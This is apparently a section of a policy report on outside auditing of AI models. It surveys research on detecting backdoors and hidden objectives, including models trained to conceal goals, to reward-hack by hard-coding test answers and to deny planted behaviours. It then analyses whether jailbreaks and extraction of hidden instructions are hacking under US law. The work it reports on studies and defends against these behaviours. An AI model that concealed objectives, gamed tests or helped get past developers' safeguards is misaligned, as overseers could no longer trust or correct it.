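Trying every three-token trigger would take millions of years, by the calculation in the last section. Gradients can guide the search by showing which changes to an input would make a chosen output more likely. A program can use them to adjust an image in small steps, but text is harder because a token can't be changed slightly. Testers therefore sometimes alter the model's internal values directly. Casper and colleagues recommend this for backdoors and other faults that are hard to reach through inputs.

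Other methods look for traces left by training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

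The scanner has a model generate text freely and relies on the memorised trigger appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor triggered by an attitude, obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to it, and that one would not have set off the backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the model. A statistic calculated from the weights identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar is an independent researcher, so outsiders can produce this kind of result when they have the weights. But the two models were tiny by commercial standards, and training designed to defeat the statistic pushed the trigger off the top of the overall ranking.

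A tester may also detect that a backdoor is active without identifying its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly in two models, but those features did not necessarily control the resulting behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors stay hidden from all of these methods, even when the tester has all the weights, though their proof covers only narrow classes of model.

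### Searching the internals for hidden objectives

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), describes the best-known exercise on hidden objectives. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers and to conceal that objective, then asked human teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

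Anthropic has since used the same model to test a tool for reading activations as text, which it describes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The model under audit had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and an automated auditor had to find the one motivation behind them. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other internal tools. Earlier tools had worked on this task by leading auditors to the training data, which this auditor did not have.

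That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. The descriptions can also be wrong, and Anthropic reports that they sometimes include details that were never in the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that because the copy that writes the descriptions is a full language model, it can infer things the activation doesn't contain. A plausible account of a motive may therefore be partly guesswork.

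In one coding test, the same tool's descriptions suggested that Claude recognised that it was being tested 16% of the time, although this never appeared in its written reasoning. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. If these descriptions are accurate, counts of test recognition based on written reasoning are too low.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared many tools on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. All the models were also trained not to admit the behaviour. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool, ending each attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

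The investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only inputs and outputs. In that method, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the model under test continued them as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that used the model's internals helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, as models often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

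The investigator was responsible for some of these failures. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An internal tool correctly highlighted the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. This investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A more capable investigator, human or automated, might have made better use of the same tool.

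*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) examined whether tools that inspect a model's internals reveal anything a tester could not learn by asking the model. The study trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, using a hidden rule. A third of the copies explained the rule truthfully, a third confidently gave a false explanation, and a third had no training in explaining it. An automated tester saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When explanations were truthful, asking worked at least as well as every internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several popular tools gave no reliable benefit. These included sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label.

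Zhong and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much a tool can help a tester predict the model's next decision. The tool can raise her best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about that decision beyond what she already has from the input, the earlier answers and any explanation. If the tool only repeats what she could have learned by asking, I is zero and so is the gain.

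Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One of their models acted on a user's gender while denying that it knew it. Internal tools helped an automated auditor guess such secrets, but the most effective techniques in every setting were textual. One was to start the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue.

An ordinary account may not give researchers enough access. The best "black-box" techniques in these experiments involve writing part of the model's reply, making it write the user's side of a conversation, or dropping the chat format. These techniques use only text, but a hosted product may not allow any of them. For a researcher with only a chat window, the relevant *AuditBench* figure is 35.5%.

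The planted behaviours may also distort the comparison, in either direction. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), prompting worked better on models that stated their planted bias more often (a correlation of 0.79), and models may state accidental faults less often. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make internal tools look more effective than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. At present, access to the weights looks most useful for finding backdoors and tracing known faults, and its advantage in finding an unknown objective is small or unproven.

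### Training data and development records

Training data can explain a fault that someone has already noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers used their activation reader to help find the training data responsible. CrowdStrike did not have DeepSeek-R1's training data and could only speculate about why the model wrote insecure code.

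Data can also reveal problems before they show up in a model's answers. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found previously unnoticed hateful and abusive material, and they suggest using the same access to investigate poisoning. Records of how the developer made the data matter too. In the subliminal learning experiments, a record of which model produced the numbers would have shown an inspector where to look. With reports of the developer's own tests, she could concentrate on what those tests left out.

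Modest disclosures can also be useful. Charnock and colleagues place a model's hidden instructions in their lowest tier of information about how a developer runs the model. If the developer in the invented case published those instructions, the researcher could skip step 2 and its prompt injection.

### Models with public weights

A tester who downloads a model with public weights and runs it on her own machines can fine-tune it or inspect its activations without anyone's permission. She has no account that could be suspended and no limit on her prompts. Most of the experiments above used such models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released all 56 of their models, and Anthropic has released versions of its activation reader for several open models. But she cannot determine from the weights what the training data contained.

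How much a researcher can learn about closed models from studying open ones depends on what she finds. Attack methods can carry over. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running an algorithm on an open model and using the result on the closed ones. But if a backdoor or hidden objective comes from one developer's training data, there is no particular reason to expect it in another's model. Finding no flaw in an open model also doesn't show that a closed product is free of flaws, because the closed product has different training and may have filters, hidden instructions and tools that change its behaviour. The results on subliminal learning, for example, differed between open models and OpenAI's service.

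If the researcher in the invented case found the same weakness in an open model, she would have a better hypothesis about the hosted one, but she would still have to test that hypothesis through her account.

### The developers' objection and some technical answers

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copied the weights could run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals. Partial access can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct some of its weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them.

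*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) illustrates how strict protection could become. It confines all work that needs the weights, including fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals, to isolated networks. Each network is at a single site and has a cap on how much data can leave. Researchers could still send in code or requests through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about know-how by arguing that developers already run a comparable risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

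One technical answer is a *secure research environment*, where auditors work on the developer's premises with full access to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts. Working on site allows the widest range of tests and keeps the model's weights in the building. But auditors have to travel there and will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could limit what they publish.

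With *remote queries*, the researcher sends in an analysis and gets back only its result. The developer can supply a mock model or mock data so that she can write and debug her code first. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this arrangement at the video platform Dailymotion, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. Without seeing the underlying data, outside researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. However, Dailymotion had to approve the question and the code. This process would be slow for a researcher who wants to browse a model's internals until something looks odd. Some results, such as the product of weights and activations, could also reveal the weights.

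A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted and can prove which code it ran. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried using one to hide the model's weights from the institute and the institute's biology questions from Anthropic. The evaluation took less than two hours to run, but it used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and both the model and the questions were already public. Beers and Toner say that using enclaves with the largest models would require significant further engineering. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar design for safety benchmarks.

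Enclaves have their own weaknesses. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that attackers can still extract secrets from them by measuring signals such as timing and power use. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), enclaves also make models harder to train and debug, which would hamper an auditor who wanted to fine-tune one. Beers and Toner say a future version of OpenMined's system might check that no one has swapped in a different model for the audit.

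Developers could also match access to risk, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for doing so. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in ability. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit a step change, or a release decision that depends on the result. Under this scheme, evaluators would not see the internals of a minor update, even though poisoned data could plant a backdoor in one.

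All four arrangements depend on the developer's consent. In OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the system's owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner conclude that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. They also conclude that lawmakers should protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, and require owners to cooperate with important research they would rather decline.

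## Is probing a model computer hacking under US law?

A researcher without the developer's consent usually tests through an ordinary account. She has permission to use the product, but perhaps not to test it this way, so she may be violating the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). No court has settled the question. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) wrote in August that no court had ruled on how the Act applies to the most advanced AI models, although lawsuits by OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, have raised the issue of how it applies to hidden instructions.

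### What the statute forbids

The most important provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies when someone deliberately enters a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information that way. The computer must be "protected", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. "Without authorization" describes outsiders who have no right to use the machine. A person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to obtain or alter information "in the computer" that she is not entitled to obtain or alter. For a researcher with a valid account, the charge would normally be exceeding authorized access.

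She can violate the Act without causing or intending harm. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, or if she acted for financial gain or to further another crime or tort. The Act has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. Federal prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith security research, which lowers the risk of prosecution but does not change what the Act covers.

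Section 1030(a)(5) punishes damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. One version of the offence is knowingly sending "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage. This version can apply even to someone who has permission to use the computer. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, questions whether ordinary language planted for an AI system to read fits that list, though "information" seems broad enough to cover it. The other versions require access without authorization, and for one of them reckless damage is enough.

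A jailbreak does not obviously damage anything, because it changes one answer in one conversation and leaves the model's weights as they were. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) took a wider view of damage. It said that an attack on an online platform likely violated the Act because the attacker had altered the integrity of the output. Applied to language models, that reasoning would count every trick question that produces a wrong answer as damage. Sending so many requests that the service slows for other people is more plausibly damage, and so is planting false examples in conversations that the developer later uses for training. The 30,000 prompts in step 1 of the invented case, spread over a day, would arrive about once every three seconds, which would hardly slow a large commercial service.

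A company suing under the Act in a case like this would have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the reasonable cost of investigating and responding. If its engineers cost $150 an hour, 34 hours spent looking into strange prompts would be enough. The Supreme Court has suggested that "loss" should mean technological harm, such as corrupted files. But Pfefferkorn (2022), in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, found that lower courts had followed this suggestion only where their own precedents already took a narrow view. Her article is about companies that count the cost of fixing a reported vulnerability as a loss, which would make researchers pay to repair flaws they didn't create. The $5,000 threshold is therefore easy to meet in some courts, but the company still has to prove that the researcher violated the Act.

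### Van Buren and broken terms

Until 2021, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate US computer hacking law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in a way its terms forbade could count as exceeding authorized access, and that the risk depended on which court heard the case.

The Supreme Court removed most of that risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but department rules allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, even though his purpose was forbidden.

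Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or particular areas within it, "such as files, folders, or databases". People may be guilty if they enter an area closed to them, whatever their purpose, but not merely because they had a bad reason for entering one open to them. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court rejected the government's reading partly because it would have made liability depend on limits written anywhere, including private agreements such as terms of service.

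However, the Court did not define a gate. In footnote 8, it declined to decide whether only technological limits can close one or whether contracts and policies can too. American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes uncertainty about terms of service and cease-and-desist letters, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly. The footnote might also help defendants. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court Narrows CFAA* notes that Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, has suggested the footnote may mean that getting past a code-based barrier is not always enough for a violation. A Lawfare commentary says another footnote seems to treat authentication, such as a password check, as important.

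In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics planned to test websites for discrimination in housing and jobs by creating fictitious accounts and collecting data automatically, both of which the sites' terms of service forbade. They sued the Justice Department, arguing that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. *CFAA, DMCA and Security Research* (2021), a set of course notes, summarises the outcome. In 2018 the federal district court in Washington held that the Act's language about exceeding access concerns limits on access, not on use. In 2020 it held that violating terms of service was not a CFAA violation. Giving false details to open an account did not bypass an authentication gate either, because the credentials were authentic and not stolen.

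The court dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was lawful under the Act. *Sandvig* is the ruling whose facts are closest to independent AI testing. But a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and the researchers did not plan to make a website disclose anything it was built to withhold.

### The case that prompt injection is hacking

*Van Buren* protects a researcher who only breaks a promise, but it may not protect her when she gets past a model's safeguards if those safeguards are a closed gate. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that the safeguards are a closed gate. Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, uses "prompt injection" in the broad sense that includes jailbreaks. His argument has four premises.

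1. Safeguards are code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, so they work as a gate.
2. A prompt that gets around them passes through that gate without authorization, much as an established hacking technique called SQL injection does.
3. The text that comes back is information obtained from a protected computer, whether the system had stored it or generated it on the spot.
4. The user does this intentionally. In Kilovaty's example, a chatbot refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving, then wrote one after researchers added a specially designed string of letters and symbols to the request. Nobody types such a string by accident.

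If all four are true, the user has met every element of the offence in section 1030(a)(2). In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) describes the attacker as reaching "portions of the AI" without the developers' authorization. He would limit prosecution to harmful and dangerous cases, and he accepts that some manipulation may be legitimate security research.

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examined how the Act applies to different types of prompt injection in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). They found a reasonable case for liability even when the testing is in good faith, but also room for narrower readings of the Act. Their conclusion matters more to researchers than Kilovaty's because they are sympathetic to this kind of testing and still could not rule out liability.

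The premise about intent is the easiest to grant. A careful researcher writes down what she is trying to make the model do, and those notes would prove her intent. She could still argue that she did not knowingly access anything off limits, but that argument depends on whether there was a barrier to access.

### Is a refusal a gate or a speed bump?

Kilovaty raises the main objection himself. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump" and treats only getting past a real barrier as a crime. Kilovaty says this distinction is hard to apply to generative AI, and that the law may need a new approach to authorization that looks more at the user's intent and the model's output. This is a substantial concession, because a court deciding a case now has to apply the existing statute.

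He also calls the restrictions "hard-coded", which is only partly accurate. A developer may run separate filtering software that checks prompts and answers and blocks some of them. But the model's own refusals come from training. No line of code contains the rule, and the same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The secrecy of hidden instructions can be weaker still, since it may rest on a sentence asking the model to keep them private. Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that language models process the operator's instructions and outside text as one stream, with "no enforced boundary" between them.

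A barrier can count even if some people get past it, as with a lock that can be picked, so it proves little that, as Khanna notes, OpenAI has said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The stronger objection to treating a model's refusal as a barrier is that it doesn't separate people who may enter from those who may not. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of a model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool, but might provide one if the user tells it to act as a cybersecurity teacher and asks for an example. The same person with the same account could get both answers. *Mirage* concludes that it is "a stretch" to call this hacking, because the user has not bypassed any actual code restriction or faked a password.

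SQL injection is the best reply to that objection, because it doesn't involve a faked password either. Many websites insert whatever a visitor types into a database command written in SQL. An attacker can type characters that end the expected entry, such as a surname, and begin a new command that makes the database return other customers' records. Kerr calls this "unauthorized and illegal" in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). According to Khanna's summary, Kerr reasons that it is contrary to a browser's intended function and violates shared norms about the proper way to reach information on a server.

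SQL injection and jailbreaking both exploit a system that mixes instructions with data. The norms for using these systems differ, though, because a surname box is meant for surnames, while a chat box is meant for any request a user can put into words, including role-play and hypothetical questions. SQL injection also retrieves records that belong to someone else, whereas a typical jailbreak produces an answer for the person who asked. The analogy gets stronger the closer a prompt comes to taking something the developer or another customer has stored, and it would fit well if a prompt made a hosted assistant return another user's files.

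Khanna argues that an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or email (*indirect* prompt injection) passes through no gate, because he puts the text in his own content and the system reads it with its owner's permission. Khanna considers this a gap in the law that Congress should close. The gap hardly matters for a researcher who plants instructions on her own page and sends her own agent to read them, since she has permission to use both.

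### What is off limits, and was it ever in the computer?

*Van Buren* concerned areas of a computer, and a model has no obvious equivalent. The developer's computers run an ordinary prompt and a jailbreak through the same weights, and forbidden answers are not stored in a locked folder. Some models send different words to different parts of the network, but for efficiency, not to enforce permissions. Kilovaty's "portions of the AI" therefore seem to be groups of possible outputs, and a court would have to extend the Supreme Court's examples some way to include them.

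The argument is even weaker when the model's weights are public. *Mirage* argues that it is also a stretch to call it hacking when a user downloads a model and fine-tunes away its refusals, because the developer has already given the user access to the whole model.

Whether the statute covers newly generated text is also unclear. Kilovaty says it makes little difference whether the information was stored or generated in response to the prompt. Section 1030(a)(2)(C) read alone gives him some support, because it refers to information obtained "from" a protected computer, and a hosted model's answer does come from one. But the definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information "in the computer" that the user is not entitled to obtain, and an insulting poem that did not exist until the user asked for it fits that definition badly. The poem was briefly in the computer before it reached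 the user's screen, but counting that would make the phrase nearly meaningless.

This objection does not cover everything a model can produce. If a prompt draws out a private document that the model memorised in training, the information was arguably already in the weights. Hidden instructions are a clearer case, because the developer wrote them beforehand and keeps them on its servers. Extracting them therefore carries a greater risk of a hacking claim than most jailbreaks do, even though a jailbreak may produce far more dangerous text.

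Kilovaty sees a related problem with the felony threshold, which depends on the information's value rather than its danger. Working malware might have no clear market price, while well-tested hidden instructions could be worth more than $5,000 to a competitor. The statute might then treat a researcher who copied the instructions more harshly than a user who obtained the malware, roughly the reverse of the priorities Kilovaty proposes.

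### Are prompts protected speech?

Prompts are writing, and Kilovaty accepts that some AI manipulation may be protected speech. But the First Amendment does not protect someone who breaks into a computer with a stolen password or an SQL injection, even though both are typed text. If a court had already decided that the researcher entered a part of the system that was closed to her, it would be unlikely to excuse her merely because she used a written prompt.

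The First Amendment is more useful to her as a reason to read the statute narrowly. In *Sandvig*, the court let a free-speech claim proceed in 2018 but never had to rule on it, because under its narrow reading of the Act the researchers' plans were not a crime. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, argued that a broad reading would chill journalism and research.

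Kilovaty's plan to separate serious from minor cases by what the model writes also raises a free speech problem. US courts are especially suspicious of laws that penalise speech because of its content. They allow exceptions, including for child sexual abuse material, which is one of Kilovaty's examples. But he also lists instructions for hotwiring a car, which people can generally publish legally. It would be hard to justify punishing someone for getting a model to write something she could legally have written herself.

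### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent ruling on authorization came in a lawsuit over an AI shopping assistant. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI Assistant can find products on Amazon and buy them when a user asks. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon said before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity, which had been told this directly, declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

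In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 decision, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had given it permission.

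The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon from there. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The panel concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability.

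The Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, the district judge narrowed that complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

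The August ruling gives an independent tester only limited help. The law firm ZwillGen observes that the decision depended on who accessed the computers, not on whether access was open or closed. A researcher who sends prompts from her own account is clearly accessing the developer's computers herself. The panel also limited its holding to the facts before it, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate its users' access through terms of service. The ruling helps her mainly because the panel was reluctant to turn ordinary users into criminals, and other courts could share that reluctance when they read the same statute.

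*Power Ventures* also remains good law because the panel distinguished it rather than overruling it. A direct order to stay out can therefore still matter in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Earlier, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2019), the same court had found that collecting public profiles against a site's express wishes probably did not violate the Act. But Sacharoff explains that the court found this because the profiles were not behind a login, which most commercial models require.

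When Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse in September, it cited a violation of its Conditions of Use in its notice to customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both that block and the amended complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

### The first two steps of the invented case

In step 1, the researcher sends 30,000 coding tasks from her own paid account and compares the answers. She doesn't try to get past a refusal or reach anyone else's data. A guide by Park and Albert, quoted in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, says a researcher doesn't violate the CFAA if everything she accesses is public or covered by valid credentials issued to her. (Albert also co-wrote the paper that found a reasonable case against prompt injection.) Even if the developer's terms ban automated queries,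 *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* both favor treating that as a breach of contract. She can be highly confident that step 1 is not hacking, but footnote 8 means she can't be certain.

That confidence would drop if the developer personally told her in writing to stop, or closed her account. If she then opened another account under a different name, her position would resemble the defendant's in *Power Ventures*. *Sandvig* would still support her use of a false name, but nobody had individually told the researchers in that case to leave. Using several accounts to evade a limit on the number of prompts would also be riskier than staying within it, and would make it easier to bring a claim that she had slowed the service.

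Step 2 is harder to judge. She intends to obtain the hidden instructions, which are stored as text and which the developer has tried to keep private. The SQL comparison is strongest here, and the objection about newly generated text does not apply. Her defence therefore rests mainly on the argument that she passed through no gate of the kind that matters under *Van Buren*. She can argue that telling a model to keep a secret does not close off an area of a computer, and that a user with a valid login who persuades the model to reveal the text has not bypassed a barrier. That seems the better reading of the statute, especially with the rule of lenity, but it is a prediction about courts that have not considered the question. A developer's claim might survive the first stage of a lawsuit.

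How she obtains the text also matters. If she asks for the instructions and the model prints them, it is hard to say she bypassed anything. Pretending to be one of the developer's engineers looks worse, though by the reasoning in *Sandvig*, lying from an authentic account differs from using stolen credentials. The developer would have its best argument if her prompt defeated a separate filter built to stop the instructions from leaking, because that filter is the part of the system closest to a code-based gate.

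Skipping step 2 would be safer, but it would leave the source of the weak code uncertain. Even if McCarthy is right about the CFAA, California's hacking statute, which she describes as broader, could still apply.

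## Can a developer sue under copyright, trade secret or contract law?

A developer that is unsure of its hacking claim can add other claims to the same lawsuit. OpenEvidence did this in February 2025, when it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, over attempts to make OpenEvidence's medical chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. It accused Pathway of hacking, breaking technical locks, stealing trade secrets, breaching a contract and competing unfairly. In a later suit over similar conduct, OpenEvidence withdrew its trade secret and copyright claims, while its contract claim survived a motion to dismiss. Researchers probably face a similar pattern of risk. A developer can most easily show that a researcher broke its terms, though it may struggle to show that the breach caused it any loss.

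### Section 1201 and the 2024 rulemaking

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if people ordinarily need information, a process or a treatment authorised by the copyright owner to access the work. Passwords and encryption are the standard examples. Circumventing a measure means decrypting or descrambling the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

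Courts disagree about whether bypassing a technical protection is enough for liability. The Federal Circuit held in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) that the circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement, but the Ninth Circuit declined to follow it in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). A plaintiff who cannot prove a loss can ask for statutory damages, normally $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of 500 extraction prompts as a separate act, the minimum would be $100,000.

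The section has a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One of these covers good-faith security research, and its definition of good faith nearly matches the one the Justice Department adopted in 2022. The researcher must work on a device she acquired lawfully, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own machine can meet this condition, but an uninvited tester of a hosted model usually can't. The researcher must also be looking for a security flaw, which excludes most research on bias or other harmful answers.

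AI researchers asked for a broader exemption in the rulemaking that ended in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the exemption would have covered "trustworthiness" research, including work on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, supported it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Justice Department and members of Congress also sent letters calling for specific legal protections for AI research.

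Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI mattered but found that the problems the researchers described came from platforms' control over their own services, not from section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. Suzy Wilson, another official at the Office, said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy and that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

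The refusal therefore came with some good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three techniques that the Office did not consider circumvention:

- using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) quotes the Register's finding that section 1201 does not inhibit research that bypasses "algorithmic safeguards via adversarial prompting and fine-tuning". According to Pathway's summary, she reasoned that a hostile prompt is technologically indistinguishable from an ordinary one. This reasoning is persuasive for a model's own refusals, which fit poorly into the gates-up-or-down inquiry in *Van Buren* for much the same reason.

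However, this is only the Office's reading of the section, and a court can disagree. An exemption would have had the force of law. The opinion also doesn't cover other statutes, such as the CFAA, under which opening a new account after a ban is riskier. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research with a purpose other than security.

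The next rulemaking is due to finish in October 2027. Any petition that repeats the 2024 request will meet the same objection, because the Office is unlikely to exempt conduct it thinks the section already allows. A narrower petition about encryption might do better, because researchers could point to something the section prevents.

### When is a written instruction a lock?

A court has since ruled on a related question in a case against an AI developer. Ziff Davis, which publishes *Mashable*, *CNET* and other sites, sued OpenAI for copying its articles. Ziff Davis had instructed OpenAI's crawler to stay away using robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors may read. It claimed that OpenAI had ignored the file and so circumvented a technological measure.

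In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, dismissed that claim. Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, quotes the judge's comparison of robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". A crawler needs no key or special process to read a page that the file puts off limits, so Stein held that disregarding the file's request was not circumvention.

Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint with more detailed allegations. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to use robots.txt, found that compliance hindered its work, and then reconfigured its crawler to ignore the file. Stein refused to allow the amendment three days after the first ruling. Even if those allegations were true, the file could keep a crawler out only if the crawler's maker chose to obey it.

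This reasoning helps a researcher who disregards a rule in a developer's terms of service, because the rule is also a request addressed to her. It fits hidden instructions less well. An instruction such as "keep this text private" is addressed to the developer's model, which will often refuse to reveal the text whether or not the user agrees to the rule. The developer could argue that a refusal is more like a guard than a sign. But a user can get an answer from the model without the developer's authority, whereas she would need a password to open a locked file. The Register's view and Stein's ruling both support this point, although his ruling was not about prompts.

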